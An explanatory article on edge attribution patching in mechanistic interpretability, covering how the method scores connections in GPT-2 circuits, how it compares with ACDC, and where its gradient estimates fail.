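# Edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradient variants

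## Circuits, edges and activation patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much each internal connection of a language model matters to one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs. Researchers in this field look for circuits, which are small parts of a model's internal network that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. The direct way to test a connection is to alter it and run the model again, but this takes a separate run for every connection. EAP instead estimates the effects from a gradient, and later variants average several gradients to improve the estimate. These methods all treat the model as a graph, pair prompts in the same way, and approximate the same exact measurement.

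### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In GPT-2, the OpenAI model family used in most of this work, each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

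Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of all previous layers' outputs and the original embedding. Later layers only add to the sum, so a head in layer 2 can affect an MLP in layer 9 directly, whatever the layers between them do.

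That makes the graph easy to define. Its nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final logits. Write z(u) for the output of node u. Then

input to v = sum of z(u) over all nodes u that come before v

and every term in the sum is an edge. (GPT-2 also rescales the sum before a node uses it; in this picture the rescaling is part of the receiving node.) Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges between them. Otherwise every earlier node has an edge to every later one.

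Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a figure that follows from the model's architecture. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so there are 158 nodes including the embedding and the logits. The count treats each head as three separate destinations: its query and key, which together determine the positions it draws on, and its value, which determines what it copies from them. With layers numbered from 0, each head in layer l has 1 + 13l earlier nodes, which adds up to 870 over the twelve layers. With 12 heads per layer and three destinations per head, the heads receive 12 × 3 × 870 = 31,320 edges. The MLPs receive 870 + 144 = 1,014, since each also takes input from the 12 heads of its own layer, and the logits receive 157. The same arithmetic gives the totals that Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report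 for two larger models in *EAP-GP*.

| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 × 12 | 158 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 24 × 16 | 410 | 231,877 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 × 25 | 1,250 | 2,235,025 |

From GPT-2 small to XL, the number of parameters grows about 13-fold and the number of edges about 69-fold. Other papers count edges slightly differently. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use 32,923 edges for GPT-2 small. That is 432 more than the 32,491 counted here, or exactly three more per head, so they probably include the query, key and value links inside each head. Counting only one input per head would reduce the 32,491 edges to 11,611.

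### Paired prompts and three tasks

A circuit is defined for a particular task, which consists of pairs of prompts and a metric. The clean prompt in each pair is the one under study. The corrupted prompt keeps its form and most of its words but changes the detail that determines the answer, so differences inside the model between the two runs come from that detail rather than from grammar or topic. The metric is a single number that measures how strongly the model's output favours the clean prompt's answer.

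Indirect object identification (IOI), one of three tasks that recur throughout this literature, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads, which together detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the remaining one. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so no name repeats and "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely.

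In subject–verb agreement (SVA), the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are" or "have", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is" or "has". In Greater-Than, the clean prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 41 is correct. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so endings below 41 become plausible too.

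The metrics are these:

- Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John".
- Probability difference is the total probability of all right answers minus the total probability of all wrong ones.
- KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over the next token lies from another: the sum over tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P is the original model's distribution and Q the altered model's.

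A logit difference is the logarithm of a probability ratio. At a difference of 3.80, "Mary" is about 45 times as probable as "John"; at 0.03, the two are about equally probable. Summing logits over several answers does not give a meaningful total, so SVA and Greater-Than use probabilities. KL divergence can be computed without a list of right and wrong answers, and it is zero exactly when the alteration leaves the output distribution unchanged.

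For GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues report these averages:

| Task | Metric | Clean prompts | Corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| SVA | probability difference | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 |

On a corrupted prompt, the metric still treats the clean prompt's answer as correct. The SVA metric therefore turns negative rather than falling to zero, because after "The key on the cabinet" the model moves its probability to singular verbs, which count as wrong.

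### Patching one edge

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. For a single edge from u to v, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node. Call u's output here z′(u).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at the input to v subtract z(u) from the sum and add z′(u). Every other node that takes input from u still gets the clean value.
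4. Let v and everything after it compute as usual, and record the metric again.

The effect of the edge is the second metric value minus the first, averaged over many prompt pairs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) takes the absolute value of this effect, because an edge that suppresses the correct answer is as much a part of the mechanism as one that promotes it.

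A toy example shows how patching an edge differs from patching a whole node. Suppose node u outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Node v receives u's output plus 1, and outputs its input minus 2, or 0 if that would be negative. The metric is the sum of the two nodes' outputs. On the clean prompt, v receives 4 and outputs 2, so the metric is 3 + 2 = 5. Patching only the edge from u to v lowers v's input to 2 and its output to 0, but u still contributes 3 to the metric. The metric is then 3 + 0 = 3, so the edge's effect is −2. Patching u everywhere lowers the metric to 1 + 0 = 1, an effect of −4.

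Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used interventions of this kind to find the Greater-Than circuit. They gave the connection from the layer-10 MLP to the logits the value it takes when the start year ends in "01", and left that MLP's contribution to layer 11 unchanged, so any drop in the metric had to come from the direct connection. MLPs 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects. An MLP cannot read from other token positions, so some head has to bring it the start year. They next patched the connections into the MLPs and found the heads that do this. A list of important nodes would not have shown which heads supply which MLPs.

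Even exact activation patching can understate an edge's importance, because it alters one edge while the rest of the model can compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the name to the output in IOI, the logit difference fell by only 5%, as other heads that normally contribute little copying made up for the loss. A component can therefore have a small patching effect even if it contributes a great deal in an ordinary run. Any method that approximates activation patching has the same limitation, however accurate the approximation.

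The more pressing problem is the amount of compute required. Steps 1 and 2 happen once per prompt pair, but steps 3 and 4 need a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each edge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also counts one pass per edge for an exhaustive search. With 1,000 prompt pairs, GPT-2 small needs about 32 million prompt evaluations. GPT-2 XL has 69 times as many edges, and each pass takes roughly 13 times as much compute, so the total compute grows by a factor of about 900. Syed and colleagues found that repeated activation patching took too much compute even on GPT-2 small, and ran it only on a smaller model. The 2024 faithfulness study completed it on GPT-2 small but omitted it for GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. EAP needs far less compute because it estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes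 gradients.

### Automating the search: ACDC

Before EAP, Conmy and colleagues automated patching with a greedy search algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It starts with the full graph and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, overwriting each with its corrupted value and measuring how much the KL divergence from the original model's output rises. If the rise is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge. A higher τ yields a smaller circuit.

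ACDC keeps removed edges corrupted as the search continues, so it tests each edge with only the remaining edges intact, rather than in an otherwise intact model. It can therefore detect a backup component after the main one has been removed. The result also depends on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results. On Greater-Than, a run that used probability difference instead of KL divergence kept 68 edges, all of which are in the hand-built circuit.

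ACDC still needs about one forward pass per edge. The algorithm loops over each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly quadratically with the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. An IOI run on a coarser graph, without separate queries, keys and values, took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor; larger experiments sometimes took several hours. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor and say its main contribution is the idea that a program can search for circuits and be graded against known ones. EAP and its successors adopted this approach.

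### Faithfulness

A proposed circuit needs a test of its own, since edges that matter singly may not work together. The usual test is faithfulness. Run the model on the clean prompt, but corrupt every edge outside the circuit at once. Each node v then receives

sum over circuit edges of z(u) + sum over all other edges of z′(u)

where z(u) is u's output in this mixed run, which may already differ from its clean value because u's own input was partly corrupt. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary clean run. With none, it is equivalent to the corrupted run.

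Let m be the metric in the mixed run, b the full model's value on clean prompts and b′ its value on corrupted prompts. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues define normalised faithfulness as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

For IOI in GPT-2 small, b = 3.80 and b′ = 0.03. A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.05 scores (3.05 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.80. The study's target is a score of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges, or a logit difference of at least about 3.23 with roughly 325 to 650 edges.

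A score of 0 means that the circuit matches the corrupted run, whose metric need not be zero. An SVA circuit that gives singular and plural verbs equal probability has m = 0 and scores 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, although it cannot do the task at all. Scores can also exceed 1. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the right name in IOI, and a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model. A logit difference of 4.20 would score 1.11, which reflects a departure from the model's behaviour rather than a better circuit. An incomplete circuit can still score 1, for example if it contains only one of two identical sub-circuits that run in parallel and either one suffices.

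## The edge score: activation difference times gradient

EAP replaces the separate forward pass for each edge with a single multiplication. It scores the edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output between the two prompts by a gradient, which measures how strongly the metric responds to small changes in v's input.

### From the exact effect to an estimate

Let x(v) be v's input on the clean prompt. Let F(x) be the value the metric takes when v receives x instead and everything after v computes as usual. Patching the edge from u to v subtracts z(u) from v's input and adds z′(u), so v's input changes by

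d(u) = z′(u) − z(u)

and the exact effect of the edge is

F(x(v) + d(u)) − F(x(v))

The second term is the same for every edge, since it is just the metric on the clean prompt. The first term differs from edge to edge and needs a new forward pass each time. EAP avoids these passes with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by the straight line that touches it there. Write g(v) for the gradient of F at x(v). It contains one number for each coordinate of v's input: the rate at which the metric changes as that coordinate increases. Then

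F(x(v) + d(u)) = F(x(v)) + d(u) · g(v) + terms in the square and higher powers of d(u)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Dropping the higher-order terms and subtracting F(x(v)) leaves the EAP score:

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · g(v)

If the metric changes linearly as v's input moves from its clean to its patched value, the score equals the exact effect. Otherwise it is an estimate based only on the slope at the clean end.

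For example, suppose u outputs (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at v's input is (0.5, −0.2). The difference is (−1, 2), so the score is

(−1 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.2) = −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9

The negative sign means that corrupting the edge should lower the metric, here by about 0.9, so the edge supports the clean answer. If the metric is a logit difference that starts at 3.80, its estimated value after patching is 2.90. An edge with a positive score works against the clean answer. A score can be zero even when u's output changes a great deal and the metric is sensitive to v's input, because the parts of the change can cancel. With a gradient of (0.4, 0.2), the same change in u gives −0.4 + 0.4 = 0.

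The sign depends on the convention. Hanna and colleagues define the loss as the metric multiplied by −1 and estimate the change in that loss, so they would give this edge a score of +0.9.

### Why one backward pass is enough

A backward pass applies the chain rule from the metric back through the model, computing the gradient at every intermediate point. Training uses backward passes to compute updates to a model's weights, while EAP keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradients with respect to activations.

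All edges into v share the gradient g(v). The input to v is a sum, so adding d to any one term has the same effect on the metric as adding d to the total, whichever earlier node the term comes from. Syed and colleagues give this argument in an appendix. Because the gradient is shared, the number of model runs EAP needs does not grow with the number of edges.

In GPT-2 small, the 157 nodes other than the logits send output to later nodes. There are 445 destinations: three for each head, one for each MLP, and the logits. EAP needs 157 difference vectors and 445 gradient vectors for each prompt pair. A single matrix multiplication gives the dot products for all 69,865 combinations, of which 32,491 are real edges. The program discards the rest because they pair a node with a destination that does not come after it.

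The gradient g(v) must include only the influence that v's input has through v. The residual stream continues past v to later nodes, so the ordinary gradient at that point in the stream also includes influence through those nodes. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda (2023) suggests imagining a copy of the stream that goes only to v, while every other node uses the original. The gradient with respect to that copy is g(v).

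Because the scores are linear, the scores of all edges leaving u sum to the score for patching u everywhere, and the scores of all edges entering v sum to the score for replacing v's whole input. For example, in the previous section's toy network, u's output falls from 3 to 1, and the metric is the sum of u's and v's outputs. The two edges leaving u each have an activation difference of −2 and a gradient of 1, so each scores −2, and the score for patching u everywhere is −4. All three scores match the exact effects because v's output falls linearly from 2 to 0 as its input falls from 4 to 2.

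*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) points out that exact effects do not generally add up in this way, because corrupting two edges together can change the metric by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A sum of EAP scores is therefore a poor guide to how a whole circuit will perform, even if each score is accurate.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head computes its query, key and value by multiplying the same sum by three different weight matrices. An edge from u to the head therefore has three scores, which use the same difference d(u) but different gradients.

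The backward pass gives the gradient at the key vector, which has 64 numbers per token position in GPT-2 small, whereas u's output has 768. Multiplying this gradient by the head's key matrix converts it to 768 numbers, so the program can combine it with d(u). The same step works for queries and values.

GPT-2 rescales each node's input using layer normalisation, which complicates this conversion because it is not linear. Nanda's code keeps the scaling factor fixed at its value from the original run, even though a patch changes the size of the sum and hence the factor. Nanda considers this reasonable unless the model uses the rescaling itself to compute something. Patching a single edge should change the factor little, because one edge usually contributes only a small part of the sum.

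Separate scores show how one head affects another, which a single score per pair of heads would hide. In IOI, Nanda's scores for head 6 in layer 8, one of the heads that suppress the repeated name, showed that earlier heads that detect the repetition strongly affected its value input. Its output mainly affected the queries of later heads that copy a name to the answer. This fits the mechanism Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand, in which the information that a name repeats passes through this head and then influences where the copying heads attend.

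### The procedure

The complete algorithm has six steps.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output z′(u).
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store every output z(u), and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and store the gradient g(v) at every destination, with separate gradients for each head's query, key and value.
4. For every edge, compute (z′(u) − z(u)) · g(v), adding up over all coordinates and token positions.
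5. Take the absolute value, repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other prompt pairs, and average.
6. Sort the edges by their average score and keep the top k as the circuit.

Step 4 subtracts activations position by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same places. This is one reason the standard tasks swap a single name, noun or year.

The order of operations in step 5 matters. If an edge scores −0.9 on one prompt pair and +0.7 on another, the average of the absolute values is 0.8, but the absolute value of the average is only 0.1. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of attribution patching, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) follow Syed and colleagues in taking absolute values first, so that effects in opposite directions do not hide an important component. However, they define the true contribution as the absolute value of the average effect.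 An edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half can therefore get a high score even though its true contribution, by this definition, is near zero.

Wu and Barez instead define an edge's score as the signed average over the dataset. They argue that averaging dilutes edges that score highly on only a few prompts, because gradients on a single prompt are noisy. In a test on IOI, they built 1,000-edge circuits in GPT-2 small with a later variant of EAP that averages several gradients. A circuit based on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits based on single prompts recovered less than 50% on average. This supports using many prompt pairs, but it does not settle whether to average before or after taking absolute values.

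Taking absolute values before ranking the edges is important because some edges in a real mechanism have positive scores. In IOI, Syed and colleagues found an average score of −0.09 for edges leaving the heads that copy the correct name and +0.31 for edges leaving the "negative" heads, which lower that name's logit. Keeping only the edges that help the metric would remove the negative heads and make the circuit a less accurate description of the model.

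### What it costs

A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so EAP uses the equivalent of about four forward passes per prompt pair. In general, with n prompts and k components, the number of passes falls from the order of n × k to the order of n (Sun, 2025, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*). For 1,000 prompt pairs on GPT-2 small, EAP takes 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes instead of about 32 million forward passes.

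Patching each head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt takes about 120,000 separate patches. Nanda estimated that attribution patching reduces the compute 30,000-fold, because it needs only the equivalent of four forward passes. The same calculation for the model's 2,235,025 edges gives a roughly 560,000-fold reduction. Nanda called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a sensible search would patch whole layers first and examine only the important ones in detail.

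ACDC is a fairer comparison because researchers use it in practice. It needs about one forward pass per edge, or some 32,000 passes per prompt pair on GPT-2 small, which is roughly 8,000 times the compute of EAP. The number of edge scores in EAP still grows with the square of the number of nodes, but each extra score needs only a dot product instead of a run of the model.

Some searches are hardly possible without such a shortcut. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Patching each one separately would take as many forward passes.

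### Where the method came from

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, as part of an unfinished project with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, and published it in the 2023 post. Most of the post is about scoring whole nodes, but a section on connections between nodes contains the edge formula. Hanna and colleagues therefore credit Nanda with EAP, although Syed and colleagues named the method, turned it into an algorithm for finding circuits and tested it against known circuits.

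Kramár and colleagues trace this Taylor approximation to papers by Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017. The Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), a 2019 method by Michel, Levy and Neubig for removing unneeded attention heads, uses nearly the same formula. Conmy and colleagues adapted HISP to corrupted activations to compare it with ACDC, and noted that the result matches attribution patching on nodes except for the absolute value.

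Nanda's version reverses the direction derived above by inserting clean activations into the corrupted run and using the gradient from that run. A positive score therefore means that restoring the clean value moves the metric towards the clean answer. The two directions can pick out different components. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect. If the answer requires both heads, only corrupting one has an effect. Syed and colleagues corrupted the clean run, as did Hanna and colleagues.

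Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses by computing all the scores and then checking the highest with real activation patching. Missing an important component is worse here than flagging an unimportant one, because checking the highest scores reveals only the second error. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda expected the approximation to work particularly well for edges, because patching one connection is a very small change.

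### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. Two were IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. The third, Docstring, uses a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs, trained on English text and Python code. The model must continue a Python function's documentation with the right variable name, and Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had worked out which heads do this.

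The test treats the hand-found circuit as the ground truth and measures how well each method recovers its edges. For a given circuit size k, the true-positive rate is the share of ground-truth edges that the method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Plotting the first against the second for every k gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

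EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on Docstring. EAP could not use KL divergence. On the unaltered clean run, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore ran EAP with a task-specific metric, such as logit difference, and ran ACDC with both KL divergence and the task-specific metric.

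Earlier AUCs from Conmy and colleagues for ACDC and the adapted version of HISP help to interpret the result. This version of HISP scores nodes and then keeps every edge between the nodes it selects.

| Task | Edges in hand-found circuit | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task metric | HISP, task metric | Winner in the EAP comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 | EAP |
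| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 | EAP |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 | ACDC, KL divergence |

With the task metric, gradient scores for nodes had already beaten ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than. ACDC did better on those two tasks only with KL divergence. On IOI, one likely reason is that removing a negative head raises the logit difference, which ACDC treats as an improvement when it tries to keep that difference high. Conmy and colleagues report that these runs never recovered negative heads. Gradient scores can keep them when absolute values are used. Scoring edges instead of nodes probably explains much of EAP's further gain, since EAP can keep an important node without keeping all of its connections.

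The scores also separate the hand-found edges from the rest. In the 2024 version of their paper, Syed and colleagues report that IOI scores have a standard deviation of 0.140 inside the hand-found circuit and 0.008 outside it, a ratio of about 17. The ratio is about 12 for Greater-Than and only about 4 for Docstring, the task on which EAP did not perform best. On IOI, only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

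A method can have a high AUC and still return a circuit with many wrong edges, because nearly all edges in the model lie outside the ground-truth circuit. Suppose a method keeps 1,000 edges for IOI and half of them are wrong. The false-positive rate is then only 1.6%, because roughly 31,900 edges lie outside the hand-found circuit.

The ground truth is also unreliable. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-found circuits are imperfect, which adds noise to the comparison, and that they cannot apply the test to tasks nobody yet understands. Conmy and colleagues, who turned the published circuits into lists of edges, expect the lists to include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. For IOI, they connected every head in one group to every head in the next wherever the original diagram linked the two groups. For Greater-Than, they left out many early connections that the published circuit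 includes, because they would have made up more than half the list.

The Docstring list is the most doubtful. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested the connections but had no software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues ran the resulting 37-edge circuit, its average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it favoured a wrong variable name. ACDC's higher score on this task therefore means that it agreed with the researchers' description, even though the circuit they described does not perform the task by itself. The IOI and Greater-Than lists are more reliable. The IOI circuit reaches a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and the Greater-Than circuit reaches a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84%.

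The paper's title, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore overstates its evidence, since EAP beat ACDC in only two of three comparisons, and the reference circuits were imperfect. The result still mattered in 2023 because EAP was competitive with ACDC while using a small fraction of the compute. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues made faithfulness the main test instead of overlap with hand-found circuits. Syed and colleagues also found that EAP's scores only weakly matched the exact effects of patching, so its success did not come from accurate estimates.

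## When one gradient gives the wrong score

An EAP score depends on the slope of the metric at a single point, the clean run. If that slope changes on the way to the corrupted value, the score can be too large, too small or zero.

### Flat gradients

Suppose the metric depends on one activation a through F(a) = min(a, 1), which rises until a reaches 1 and then stays there. On the clean prompt a is 2, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. But the slope at a = 2 is 0, so the EAP score is

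(0 − 2) × 0 = 0

The edge accounts for the whole behaviour, but EAP ranks it last because of saturation. The metric is flat near the clean value, although a large enough change from that value would affect it.

A nonzero gradient can also cause this problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, gives the example of a function that rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. These values match f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Multiplying the slope at 1 by the change in input gives about a thirtieth of the actual rise, while using the slope at 0, which is 5, overstates the rise about fivefold.

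In a transformer, attention weights often saturate. Kramár and colleagues point out that when a single key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If a head chooses between two token positions and the first has an attention score 6 higher than the second, the first gets a weight of 0.998. If corruption makes the scores equal, that weight falls by 0.498 to 0.5. The slope at the clean value is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, about 34 times too small. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys that mattered a great deal but ranked low. Patching many of these changed the attention weights substantially, as saturation would predict.

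MLPs have a similar problem because their activation functions are nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. A neuron that is inactive on the clean prompt and active on the corrupted one can have a large effect but almost no gradient.

### Curvature

A gradient that is far from zero can also give an estimate of the wrong size. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the estimate is exactly twice the true change. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the same input. With an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to 0 reduces the product to 0, so the true change is 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the input's change of 3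 gives an estimate of 360.

EAP partly avoids this error by scoring a head's query and key edges separately. Corrupting only the query also removes 180, and the score for that edge alone is correct. But the doubling returns when an earlier node supplies both the query and the key. The backward pass adds the two contributions, so the scores of edges into that node count the same product twice.

Syed and colleagues measured the total error on the Docstring task, where the model was small enough for them to patch every edge. The EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

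The slope is weak evidence that EAP scores are generally twice the exact effects. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 implies a correlation of 0.52, so the standard deviation of the exact effects is about 1.02 times that of the EAP scores. The two sets of numbers are therefore about equally large overall, and the slope is near one half mainly because they agree poorly.

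Individual edges give more direct evidence. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the most extreme score and moved its activation from the clean to the corrupted value in small steps. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off. EAP extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at the clean end, so it predicted a much larger increase than the slight one that occurred. Two other outliers, both edges from the embeddings, gave curves of the same shape. Syed and colleagues suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, so edges between heads may behave differently.

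When EAP overstates an edge's importance, the error is relatively easy to fix. When Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP had selected, the combination recovered the Docstring circuit better than EAP alone. But ACDC can only remove edges from that graph, so it cannot restore edges that EAP left out because it scored them too low.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that on IOI, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4. The head ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching.

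### Effects that cancel

A component usually affects the output both directly, by adding to the logits, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. If these effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small relative error in one can become a large relative error in the total.

Suppose corrupting a node lowers the metric by 10 through the direct path and raises it by 9 through a later layer, so the exact effect is −1. If the gradient overstates the effect through the later layer by 10%, the estimate is −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, a tenth of the true size. This can happen even if no part of the model is saturated.

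To check for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means indirect effects offset most of the direct one. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median was 0.77. Three badly underrated neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the cancellation explanation well, but the third has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect paths.

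Effects can also cancel inside a single attention head. Edin and colleagues describe a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both lowers it to 0. The gradient with respect to each attention score is zero, because raising one of the first two weights lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged.

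Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It hides a component's importance from exact patching too, as the backup heads in IOI do, so EAP's estimate is correct here. Their method changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of altering several attention scores together.

### Metrics at their minimum

The comparison with ACDC already ran into a metric that gives every edge a score of zero: KL divergence from the clean output. To see why, let P be the clean distribution over the next token and Q the distribution after a change. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the logit of token t is

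Q(t) − P(t)

On the clean run, Q equals P, so the gradient of the divergence is zero for every token's logit. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, lowering the first token's logit by 1 produces a divergence of about 0.095, but the linear estimate is 0. Saturation still leaves some edges with useful gradients, whereas here any ranking of edges would consist of rounding error. One can choose another metric or take gradients at points other than the clean run, as Hanna and colleagues do by blending the clean and corrupted inputs.

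Training loss can cause a similar problem. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained small transformers to track nested brackets and compared attribution patching with the measured effect of replacing each component's output with its average. Across five training runs, the correlations were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585. McCann describes this as anti-correlation at convergence, when training has stopped improving the model, and proposes that it occurs because the gradient near a minimum of the loss is small and mostly noise.

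The estimates were unreliable, but there is little evidence that they were systematically reversed. Each correlation is based on only ten components, so it must reach about 0.63 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only one of the five reaches that threshold, and only just, and their average is −0.07.

McCann's explanation suits the bracket models, which are almost always right. When a prediction is correct and confident, the gradient of the loss at the logits is nearly zero, for the same reason as with KL divergence. The explanation fits less well for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, where McCann found a correlation of 0.05 over six whole layers. That model is often wrong about ordinary text, so its loss is far from zero. Removing an entire layer is also a very large change, which alone could make a linear estimate fail. EAP normally scores smaller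 pieces and uses metrics such as logit difference, which are not at a minimum on the clean run. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the loss as the metric than against EAP in general.

### The missing edge in subject–verb agreement

One wrong score can make a circuit unfaithful even if most of the others are good. Hanna and colleagues found the clearest case on the SVA task in GPT-2 small, where EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first-layer MLP (MLP 0). Activation patching gave this edge a high score, and the circuit can't be faithful without the edge.

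If none of a node's incoming edges are in the circuit, the node receives only corrupted input and computes what it would on the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues remove such nodes, along with nodes whose output goes nowhere, before they test a circuit. Removing MLP 0 can leave a later head without any input, and removing that head can do the same to the next one. In SVA, this process removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, because no chain of selected edges connected the embeddings to the logits. EAP's circuits remained completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges were selected, of which 807 were left after the removal.

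Comparing the circuits by their overlap would have hidden the problem. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit began to share more nodes and edges with the activation-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. (EAP-IG is the variant that averages gradients.) Yet EAP's circuit had poor faithfulness, while the other two did well.

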